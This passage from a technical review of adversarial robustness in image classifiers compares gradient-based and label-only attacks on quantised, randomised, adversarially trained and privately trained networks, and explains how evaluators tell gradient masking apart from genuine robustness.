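Quantisation software can produce an even more misleading result. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, attacked 8-bit networks that classify office objects. A strong Carlini–Wagner attack reduced a 32-bit ResNet-18 to zero accuracy but left the 8-bit version at 87.9 per cent, against 88.3 per cent with no attack. The 8-bit ResNet-50 did slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones. Carlini–Wagner needs a backward pass, which their quantisation software couldn't run. The attack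 evidently had no useful gradient, and Shen and colleagues attributed the result to gradient masking. Heavy salt-and-pepper noise, which needs no gradient, reduced the 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy to 44.8 per cent.

### Label-only attacks on rounded networks

Bernhard and colleagues ran no label-only attack, but Costa and Pinto (2024) did in *David and Goliath*, using networks built for microcontrollers. They did not attack the quantised networks with direct gradients, because the number format varies within each layer and gives no exact derivative. Attacking a version converted entirely back to 32 bits would be a transfer attack.

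Huckelberry and colleagues reproduce those CIFAR-10 results alongside the results of their own attack. They queried the target for 50,000 labels, used them to train a substitute model without rounding, and ran PGD on the substitute.

| Attack | Accuracy, 32-bit | L∞ change | Accuracy, 8-bit | L∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (scores) | 24.7% | 0.05 | 87.5% | 0.00 |
| Square Attack (scores) | 6.1% | 0.01 | 82.3% | 0.01 |
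| Boundary Attack (labels) | 7.7% | 0.01 | 6.5% | 0.08 |
| GeoDA (labels) | 11.0% | 0.03 | 13.0% | 0.08 |
| PGD on a substitute | 40.2% | 0.03 | 38.0% | 0.03 |

Score-based attacks nearly stopped working on the 8-bit network, while the two label-only attacks fooled it on about as many images as before. However, for label-only attacks, the distance between the original and adversarial images matters more than the number of successes, and for the Boundary Attack it rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

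Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding moves the boundary further from the images. An eightfold increase in distance is hard to believe, given the last row. PGD images with perturbations limited to 0.03 fooled the 8-bit and 32-bit networks about equally often, and they fooled the 8-bit network on more than half of the images it had classified correctly. The Boundary Attack probably stopped much further from the original images than the nearest misclassified points.

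The boundary attack's small steps may explain this, because these networks also store their input in 8 bits. Suppose the current image is an L2 distance of 1 from the original and the attack takes a sideways step of 1 per cent of that distance. Spread over 3,072 values, the step changes each by about 0.0002, roughly a twentieth of one 8-bit level. Most values round back to where they were, so the query provides almost no new information.

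The transfer result also weakens the claim by Huckelberry and colleagues that their attack exploits a weakness specific to rounded networks. Their attack works equally well on rounded and unrounded networks. The difference between the two is in how badly the score-based attacks perform.

On a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, the Boundary Attack failed on every image at both precisions. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this to the simple boundary between two classes. I don't find that convincing, since a random image labelled "no person" is a valid starting point for every photograph of a person. A fault in the set-up seems more likely. Rounding didn't cause the failure, because the attack failed identically at 32 bits.

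*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares seven kinds of one-bit ResNet-18 with an ordinary one under label-only attacks, allowing 10,000 queries per image. One of these attacks, the Evolutionary attack, adapts its random steps as it goes. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after each attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 except where noted.

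| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32-bit | CIFAR-10, 1-bit | ImageNet, 32-bit | ImageNet, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (0.003 on ImageNet) | 7.9% | 0–4.6% | 2.5% | 5.7–26.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |
| Evolutionary | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the one-bit networks were easier to fool with gradient attacks and harder to fool with label-only attacks, the opposite of what happened with distillation. Within a limit of 0.03, PGD fooled them on over 95 per cent of images and the Boundary Attack on about 30 per cent, so label-only attacks missed most of the adversarial examples. Gradient attacks at 0.03 also reduced the one-bit ImageNet networks to zero accuracy, so label-only attacks missed many examples on that dataset too.

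Zhao and colleagues suggest that one-bit networks rely on smaller regions of the image, which a random search is less likely to hit. Another possible explanation is the stepped boundary. In the two-bit toy model, a Boundary Attack that reaches (0.6, 0.5) is on a flat stretch of boundary, 0.2 directly above the original. Short sideways steps all lead to correctly labelled points, so the attack stops there, although misclassified points begin only 0.1 from the original, just past (0.5, 0.3). To escape, it would need a sideways step about half as long as its distance from the original. The unrounded model's boundary is straight, so the attack does not get stuck in this way.

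### Averaging gradients over randomness

A randomised model includes random steps in its computation, such as resizing each image to a random size or switching off randomly chosen units. The same image can therefore get different labels on different queries. The model's decision boundary is the set of images at which the most frequent label changes.

Galloway and colleagues found that randomly rounding the weights of just one layer greatly weakened iterative attacks. Each gradient describes only the version of the network that happened to run, and the next query uses another version. Athalye and colleagues answer this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If t is one random transformation of the image, then

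$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

The average on the right estimates the gradient of the model's average output, which is no longer random.

Suppose the toy model's slope along b is −4 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8. A single gradient has the wrong sign 31 per cent of the time. Averaging 16 gradients cuts the standard deviation to 2 and the chance of a wrong sign to 2.3 per cent. Each step then needs 16 forward and backward passes, which is usually feasible for a white-box attacker.

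Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked were randomised: one switched off units at random, and the other randomly resized and padded the image. The attacks reduced both to 0 per cent accuracy. Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't rely on a false assumption about the derivative, as the straight-through estimator does, so taking more samples tends to bring the estimate closer to the true average.

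### What one wrong label costs

Random labels interfere with each decision a label-only attack makes. If an image that the model usually classifies correctly gets a wrong label by chance, the Boundary Attack may accept it and continue towards the original image. The attack never moves further from the original, so it can't undo the mistake. After enough of these mistakes, it returns a very small perturbation that rarely fools the model.

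An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority. If a label is wrong with probability 0.2 on each independent query, the majority of five is wrong when at least three are:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

Five queries therefore reduce the error from 20 to about 6 per cent. A binary search makes many decisions in a row, however. HopSkipJump needs about 18 on a CIFAR-10 image, and if each has the same chance of error, the costs are as follows:

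| Queries per decision | Chance of a wrong decision | Queries in total | Chance that all 18 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 90 | 34% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 270 | 93% |

Wrong labels affect a real search less. Labels usually vary less far from the boundary, where the first steps take place, and an error late in the search changes the result only slightly.

HopSkipJump can estimate the boundary's direction without a majority vote over repeated queries. Random label flips with probability 0.2 shrink the average signal to 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6 of its size without changing its direction. In a space with many dimensions, the attacker therefore needs about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many random directions to get the same accuracy, which takes fewer queries than repeating each one five times.

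### Adding noise near the boundary

Adding noise to every answer causes mistakes on ordinary images. In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) reduce these mistakes by adding noise only when the model's highest probability is below a threshold θ. Their defence adds independent normal noise, with standard deviation 0.1 in the main tests, to each class's probability and returns the class with the highest result. Natural images seldom fall below the threshold, but label-only attacks have to query near the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

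With θ = 0.7, a toy-model image with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 gets the wrong label on about 20 per cent of queries, as calculated above. The original image, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, gets the wrong label on about 2 per cent.

The effect is much larger with 1,000 classes. Among 1,000 random draws with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest is typically about 0.32. If the leading class has a probability of 0.25, some irrelevant class will often rank above it.

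Aithal and Li tested attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class. The table shows how often each attack's final image got that label:

| Test images | Attack | No defence | Lower θ | Higher θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (θ = 0.5 or 0.7) | Sign-OPT | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 18% | 7% |
| ImageNet (θ = 0.1 or 0.3) | Boundary Attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sign-OPT | 100% | 14% | 0% |
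| | HopSkipJump | 100% | 34% | 0% |

The defence reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet at θ = 0.3, and hardly reduced it on the better CIFAR-10 network. Score-based attacks also did badly against it. The success rate of GenAttack, which evolves a population of candidate images, fell from nearly 99 per cent to zero on CIFAR-10.

The noise does not protect against a white-box attacker, who can compute FGSM or PGD on the network before the noise is added. Its effect is roughly the opposite of distillation's. Aithal and Li left transfer attacks to future work.

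The tests also covered attackers who adapt to the defence, but only by changing the step size or raising the limit on queries. In one test, raising the limit from 10,000 to 10 billion had little effect. The attacks can't have used nearly that many, since 10 billion queries at 10,000 a second would take over 11 days for one image. The test shows that these attacks, used as published, make little progress however long they run.

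An attacker can counter the noise more effectively by repeating queries, which Aithal and Li did not test. The noise has the same distribution for every class, so the class with the highest probability before the noise is added is still the most frequent answer afterwards. The defence therefore does not move the decision boundary, and an attacker who repeats a query enough times can recover the original label.

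The number of times an attacker must repeat a query depends on how close the image is to the boundary. If a two-way label is wrong with probability 0.45, taking the majority of five queries reduces the error only to 0.41. Reducing it to 0.058 takes about 245 queries, compared with five when the initial error is 0.2. A limit on queries would make this harder, though the attacker can use fewer by searching slightly further from the boundary.

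Repeating a query also helps the attacker only if the noise is fresh each time. A defender could calculate the noise from the image, so that identical queries get identical answers. The attacker would then have to vary each image very slightly and take a vote over the copies.

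## Changes that move the decision boundary

Training can move a network's decision boundary, whereas scaling its logits or adding noise to its answers leaves the boundary where it was. If training leaves every mislabelled image further from the original, every attack has to make a larger change, whatever signal it uses. But an attack that needs a larger change doesn't prove that the mislabelled images are further away, because the attack may just be searching badly.

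### Training on the worst image within the budget

The best-known way to move the boundary on purpose is adversarial training on PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the change with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the designer's, choosing weights that keep even this loss low. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by running PGD on each batch of images, and then take an ordinary training step on the results. A classic theorem by Danskin supports this shortcut. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, a small step that lowers the loss at that one image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly here, but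 the loss on PGD images fell steadily during their training runs.

A linear model shows why this should move the boundary rather than hide the gradient. With two classes, weights w and margin m, the worst change lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the training loss for one image is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

For the toy model at (0.6, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, the worst-case margin is −0.1 and the loss is 0.74. Multiplying the logits by ten would shrink the gradient at the original image, but it would also change the worst-case margin to −1 and raise the loss to 1.31. Lowering the loss substantially requires moving the decision boundary.

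Suppose the training set also has an image of the second class at (0.2, 0.5). The table gives the distance from each image to three possible boundaries:

| Margin | L∞, first image | L∞, second image | L2, first image | L2, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a − 4b | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| a − 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2a − b − 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

No classifier can give both images an L∞ margin above 0.2, because the midpoint (0.4, 0.4) is within 0.2 of each and can have only one label. Which boundary counts as robust also depends on the norm. Training with ε = 0.18 in L∞ would rule out the third boundary, although it is the best of the three in L2.

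### The trained networks under attack

On CIFAR-10, PGD training weakened FGSM, PGD and most transferred attacks. The table gives the accuracy of two wide residual networks at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an ordinary copy | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a PGD-trained copy | 79.7% | 64.2% |

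The last row is the exception, because images made on a PGD-trained network fooled another PGD-trained network more often than an ordinary one. The two PGD-trained networks therefore seem to share weaknesses that the ordinary one lacks. Replacing the cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss made little difference, leaving the PGD-trained network with 46.8 per cent accuracy.

The same pattern holds for MNIST, where a label-only attack confirms it. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network designed by Mądry and colleagues and attacked it with an early version of HopSkipJump. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy under this attack was 13.0 per cent for an ordinary network and 98.5 per cent for the PGD-trained one. Under PGD, the figures were 0.0 and 91.1 per cent. The gradient-based attack was stronger on both networks, as one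 would expect if the gradient is useful, and both attacks were much weaker against the PGD-trained network.

### The same network in L2

Within L2 budgets, the attacks disagree. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the original PGD-trained MNIST network in several norms. The table gives the median distance at which each attack succeeded:

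| Norm | Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| | Iterative method | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | Transfer | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| | Iterative method, L2 version | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| | Transfer | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| | Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In L∞, all three attacks needed changes at least four times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one. In L2, the gradient-based attacks suggested a similar improvement, but the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples almost as close as on the ordinary network. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the adversarially trained network kept 88 per cent accuracy under the iterative method and 37 per cent under the Boundary Attack. Mądry and colleagues had measured its L2 robustness with PGD alone and reported a median distance above 5.

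The network's first layer explains the difference. Mądry and colleagues found that only three of its 32 filters had any effect, and that each of these used a single pixel. After the ReLU, each of the three outputs zero until its pixel's brightness passes a threshold. According to Tramèr and Boneh, the thresholds are close to 0.3 and 0.7.

Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a background pixel only to 0.3 and lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, so hardly any pixel crosses a threshold. The perturbation therefore barely reaches the later layers, and the network really is harder to fool at this ε.

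An L2 attacker can make larger changes to fewer pixels. Raising four background pixels from 0 to 0.7 gives an L2 distance of 1.4, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives 8.4. But the three filters have zero slope at a background pixel, so the gradient doesn't show which four pixels to raise. The Boundary Attack avoids this problem by starting from a mislabelled image in which many pixels are already past their thresholds and moving it toward the original image.

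The training protected the network only in L∞, so its L2 robustness hardly improved, and the flat thresholds kept gradient-based attacks from revealing this. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, PGD with an L2 budget of 2 left the ordinary network with 11.0 per cent accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 78.1 per cent. When they counted an image as fooled if any of three attacks succeeded, accuracy fell to 8.5 and 11.3 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

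A network trained to resist attacks in one norm can also be weak in another without any gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 4/255, then attacked it in L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Their gradient-based attack reduced accuracy to 19.4 per cent, while a label-only attack, which starts from heavy noise and restores one pixel at a time, reduced it only to 52.7 per cent. The gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples here, and the gradient-based attack's success showed that the network had little protection in L1.

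### Training in more than one norm

The obvious remedy is to train on L2 examples as well. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network only on L2 PGD examples, its robustness seemed real, with accuracy at the same budget of 2 of 74.7 per cent under PGD and 81.7 per cent under the Boundary Attack.

Training on L∞, L1 and L2 examples together brought gradient masking back. A network trained on the strongest of the three examples for each image kept 75.7 per cent accuracy under L2 PGD but 59.7 per cent under the Boundary Attack. It classified 52.4 per cent of images correctly under every attack in all three norms. The thresholds that helped against L∞ attacks also weakened the L2 training examples. As can happen in FGSM training, the network lowered its loss by weakening the attack, so training with many-step attacks doesn't rule out this failure.

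*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) supports this account. Across several MNIST networks, threshold filters were associated with weakness to label-only attacks in the L1 and L2 norms, and networks trained with a method that produced fewer of these filters resisted the attacks better.

Designers can also add a threshold by hand. Tramèr and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to an otherwise ordinary network. An iterative attack caused at most 11.4 per cent error, about as little as on the PGD-trained network. Schott and colleagues' own rounded network did less well, keeping 64 per cent accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 88 per cent for the PGD-trained one. In L2, the Boundary Attack overstated the rounded network's robustness, giving a median distance of 3.3, while DeepFool with a straight-through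 gradient reached 1.0.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust than in 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8 per cent accuracy under PGD. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21 to 70.69 per cent at the same budget of 8/255. The highest figure belongs to a 2023 network that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists as fifth on the leaderboard, so the best network presumably scores somewhat higher. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a lower range for CIFAR-10, 27 to 64 per cent, perhaps because it covers different networks.

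On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* reports that a Swin-L network combined with a method called MeanSparse has 62.12 per cent robust accuracy and 78.80 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. It also compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

### Capacity

A robust network has to give the same label throughout a box around each training image, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. Mądry and colleagues therefore argued that robustness needs a larger network. Their clearest evidence is from MNIST, where very small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked for the same networks.

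The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. These are the accuracies of a standard residual network and one with ten times as many filters per layer:

| Training | Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| PGD | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one in every test, but most of the gain was on unaltered images. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, about 55 per cent survived PGD on the standard network and 52 per cent on the wide one. The extra capacity let the network classify more images correctly, but it did not make the images it already classified correctly more resistant to attack. With ordinary training, extra capacity helped a little against FGSM and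 hardly at all against PGD.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in Inception v3 on ImageNet from half to twice the usual number. Networks trained on one-step attacks generally became more robust as they grew, while ordinarily trained networks were most robust at an intermediate size. Both papers measured the effect of capacity with gradient-based attacks, including transferred ones, so neither has a label-only result to confirm that the boundary moved.

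### Depth

The evidence on depth comes from attacks that don't use the network's own gradients. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) tested five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, four VGG networks and three DenseNets against the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and two attacks that use the model's scores. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images that every network classified correctly. Within each family, attacks on deeper networks succeeded less often and needed more visible changes.

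The larger changes found for deeper networks could mean that the boundary is further away, or only that the search was slower and had not finished. The Boundary Attack ran for only 1,000 iterations and HopSkipJump for 20. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still about fourteen times as large after 1,000 queries as after 20,000. The attacks also took longer on deeper networks, but this is weak evidence for either explanation because a deeper network takes longer to process each query.

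The trend also disappears across different designs. Juraev and colleagues found that ResNet-152 could be easier to fool than GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and about a ninth as many weights. Depth may help within a family, but showing that it moves the boundary would require a converged label-only attack or a good gradient-based one.

### Dropout, label smoothing and defective convolutions

Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, and label smoothing discourages the model from being fully confident. Either could affect attacks, though neither is designed to stop them.

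*Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a design in which most units in the early layers output zero for every image, and compared it with these. The dead units are chosen at random and stay the same during training and use. This makes fine texture hard to detect, and Luo and colleagues hoped the network would rely more on shape, which small perturbations rarely change.

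The researchers ran the Boundary Attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. In a separate test, they attacked wide residual networks with adversarial images made with FGSM and PGD on an ordinary network. The first column shows their scores converted to plain L2 distances.

| Network | Boundary Attack, median L2 distance | Accuracy, transferred FGSM | Accuracy, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
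| Ordinary | 0.150 | 52.9% | 16.0% |
| Dropout of whole channels | 0.149 | 51.6% | 14.3% |
| Dropout of square blocks | 0.137 | 51.6% | 12.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.145 | not given | not given |
| Defective convolutions | 0.328 | 86.2% | 88.4% |

Neither kind of dropout moved the boundary away from the images. Of the first four networks, the ordinary one had the largest distance, but the differences are too small to show that dropout or smoothing did any harm. This kind of dropout is switched off after training, so it adds no randomness to confuse an attacker.

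Luo and colleagues, following an earlier paper, call label smoothing a form of gradient masking. A two-class example shows one way this can happen. With a target probability of 0.95 for the true class, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Its gradient is zero there, so an attacker who reuses the training loss can't tell which way to change an image with exactly that margin. The usual cross-entropy still has a clear gradient at that point, because the wrong class has a probability of 0.05. The boundary results fit this account, but confirming it would also require a white-box attack on the smoothed network.

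The defective network's median distance was 2.2 times that of the ordinary network, which suggests that the boundary moved. This median is still well below the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so the attack fooled the network on more than half of the images within that budget. The change also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In a related test on ResNet-18, keeping only a tenth of the units in the early layers lowered it from 95.3 to 87.7 per cent.

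The defective network's accuracy on transferred images was 88.4 per cent, slightly above the 86.0 per cent of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network on similar images. But the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent when the attacker used that network's own gradient. High accuracy on transferred images may only mean that the network being tested makes different mistakes from the network used to generate the images, and defective convolutions were designed to make the network use different features.

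### Training with differential privacy

Private training can bring the boundary closer to the images and also keep PGD from detecting the change. Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about any single training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient with respect to the weights to a maximum length C, then adds random noise proportional to C and a setting σ. DP-SGD adds noise only during training, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same image.

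In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained two small network designs on MNIST in this way and attacked each network with PGD, the Boundary Attack and Carlini–Wagner. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the L2 size of the perturbations with which Carlini–Wagner fooled the network on every image.

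| Design | Training | Boundary Attack success, L2 ≤ 1 | Boundary Attack success, L2 ≤ 2 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | ordinary | 27.5% | 79.4% | 1.21 |
| | σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 75.7% | 1.06 |
| | σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Custom | ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| | σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% | 1.37 |
| | σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 0.29 |

With C = 10 and strong noise, both attacks found adversarial examples much closer to the images than on the ordinary networks. The PGD results on LeNet were consistent with this, as the success rate rose to 100 per cent with more steps. On the custom design, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100 per cent, even at an L∞ budget of 0.3. That network was still one of the most fragile, although an earlier study had read the plateau as a sign that private training can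 improve robustness.

Boenisch and colleagues found that more of the gradients inside the private networks were exactly zero, and that the rest covered a much wider range. In the custom design, they ran from about −200 to 200, compared with −10 to 10 after ordinary training. A gradient-based attack cannot reliably choose its next step from a gradient that is mostly zero and occasionally very large.

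The Carlini–Wagner attack can also overstate a network's robustness. On the custom design trained privately with σ = 2 and C = 5, it needed perturbations of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so by this measure private training had helped. The Boundary Attack fooled the same privately trained network on 95.3 per cent of images within an L2 distance of 1. Carlini–Wagner's loss avoids the saturated softmax of distilled networks, but the attack still needs a useful gradient through the earlier layers.

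With C = 1, the custom network was slightly more robust at larger distances. The Boundary Attack succeeded less often within an L2 distance of 2, Carlini–Wagner needed larger changes, and PGD did no better than on the ordinary network. On LeNet, the same settings made PGD and Carlini–Wagner more successful, so the effect depends on the network's design as well as the privacy settings.

### Front ends modelled on the eye

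In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) changed how the image enters the network. Their "retinal" model samples pixels densely around a fixation point and sparsely further away, as the eye does. Their "cortical" model takes several crops of different sizes around the same point and processes each in its own branch. Both models average their logits over five fixation points.

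Most of the tests used ten ImageNet classes, with several definitions of a successful attack. In the comparison of FGSM with PGD, an attack counted as successful only if the true class fell out of the model's top three. At an L∞ budget of 0.02, the retinal model kept 54.0 per cent accuracy under FGSM and 23.6 per cent under five-step PGD. The cortical model kept 63.6 and 34.4 per cent. Under PGD at small budgets, both were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than ordinary networks, but this advantage disappeared at larger budgets. In a preliminary Carlini–Wagner test, accuracy was 81.0 per cent for the retinal model, 75.8 per cent for the cortical model and 69.2 per cent for an ordinary network.

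Reddy and colleagues checked for masked gradients by comparing PGD with the Boundary Attack, using each to try to get an image of a panda classified as a shark. On the cortical model, the perturbation measured 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ by their metric after five steps of PGD and 2.5 × 10⁻³ after 1,000 steps of the Boundary Attack, about 300 times as large. On the retinal model, the Boundary Attack's perturbation was about 140 times as large as PGD's.

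This result is weak evidence about the boundary, because it comes from a single image and an early stage of the Boundary Attack, which can take over a million queries to converge on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack's perturbation was also larger on both new models than on an ordinary network, but after so few steps that could be due to a slower search. PGD's small perturbations do show that the gradient was useful for this image.

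A transfer test on many more images provides better evidence. At a perturbation budget of 0.005, the retinal model had 93.3 per cent accuracy on adversarial images made using an ordinary network, but only 56.1 per cent under PGD using its own gradient. Since attacking with the model's own gradient was so much more effective, gradient masking probably explains little of the improvement. The front ends seem to have moved the boundary slightly further from the images, though much less than adversarial training does.

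## Telling a hidden gradient from a more robust model

Reddy and colleagues looked for masked gradients by checking whether PGD still beat the Boundary Attack. Comparisons like this are common, but an attack may fail only because it searched badly. The most informative number after a model changes is therefore the smallest perturbation that any attack finds. A change in the attacks' ranking helps explain why some of them fail.

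In the toy model, the true distances are known. The table gives the L∞ distance at which FGSM and RayS, a label-only attack, reach the boundary from (0.6, 0.3):

| Change to the toy model | FGSM | RayS | Smallest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Logits multiplied by 1,000 | fails | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Ripple added to the margin | fails | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Noise added to answers near the boundary | 0.086 | unreliable | 0.086 |
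| Margin replaced by a − 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Only the new margin makes the model much more robust at this input. The last column is reliable because at least one attack in each row has a usable signal. If every attack in a test relied on the same damaged signal, the smallest perturbation found would be misleading too.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients, and they warn that the list may not cover every case.

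One sign of a hidden gradient is that a one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attacker could copy the single step and then improve on it, so doing worse usually means that the search got stuck, though it can also mean that the evaluator chose the steps badly. For example, on the unaltered toy model with ε = 0.1, FGSM succeeds, but five steps of 0.01 reach only (0.55, 0.35), where the margin is still 0.25. The sign applies only to attacks that use the target's own gradients, because FGSM images often transfer to other models better than iterative ones do.

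Another possible sign of a hidden gradient is that an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the extra information shouldn't hurt. This reasoning applies to ideal attackers, but an experiment compares two particular programs. A label-only attack with 50,000 queries may beat 20 steps of PGD because it searched for longer.

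Comparisons between norms need particular care. For an image with n pixel values, any perturbation δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A perturbation's L∞ norm is never larger than its L2 norm, so an L2 attack that succeeds at distance 0.29 has also found an adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 0.29. Boenisch and colleagues attacked privately trained MNIST networks. Carlini–Wagner fooled one of them on every image with L2 perturbations of 0.29, yet PGD never reached 100 per cent success on it at an L∞ budget of 0.3. If 0.29 is the largest perturbation needed and not an average, PGD missed adversarial examples within its budget. The Boundary Attack's successes at an L2 distance of 1 don't prove this, because a perturbation of that size could change a single pixel by 1, which exceeds the L∞ budget.

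With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. The attack's steps must still add up to a large enough change. Forty steps of 2/255 can't change a pixel by more than 80/255, even with no set budget. Success on every image doesn't rule out masked gradients, however. Boenisch and colleagues deliberately trained three networks with masked gradients, and an unlimited Carlini–Wagner attack still fooled all three on every image. Several of the images that fooled one network were entirely black.

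Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The rippled toy model mislabels about 0.8 per cent of the points within ε = 0.1 of the original image. FGSM finds none of them, and neither does the iterative method when it starts at the original image and takes steps of 0.01, but 1,000 random points would almost certainly include one. On images with thousands of pixels, random search is usually very weak because most random changes cancel out. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more. A fair comparison would also give PGD many random starts.

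Finally, a larger budget should allow more successes, since the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. One-step attacks are an exception because they always use the whole budget.

### Signs in published defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked seven defences with masked gradients, and only Defense-GAN partly withstood the attacks. It replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, and it kept 55 per cent accuracy on MNIST.

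Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, had already shown a warning sign in its designers' own tests. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the designers' white-box attack, at an L∞ budget of 0.031, but only 67 per cent on images made by attacking a different adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth substitute for the encoding on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50 per cent, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

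Another defence switches off units at random. Its designers had tested it with only one gradient step, which couldn't show whether an iterative attack would do better.

### HopSkipJump as a first check

Chen and colleagues proposed HopSkipJump as a first test for new defences because it needs no gradient. They tried it on three defended MNIST models with up to 50,000 queries per image. They compared it with FGSM and the iterative method in L∞, and with DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner in L2, using some versions adapted to particular defences.

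On a distilled network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86 per cent of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 1,000 queries, and on 99 per cent after 50,000. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched the Carlini–Wagner attack. An evaluator who stopped at 1,000 would have counted about one image in seven as robust because the attack had used too few queries.

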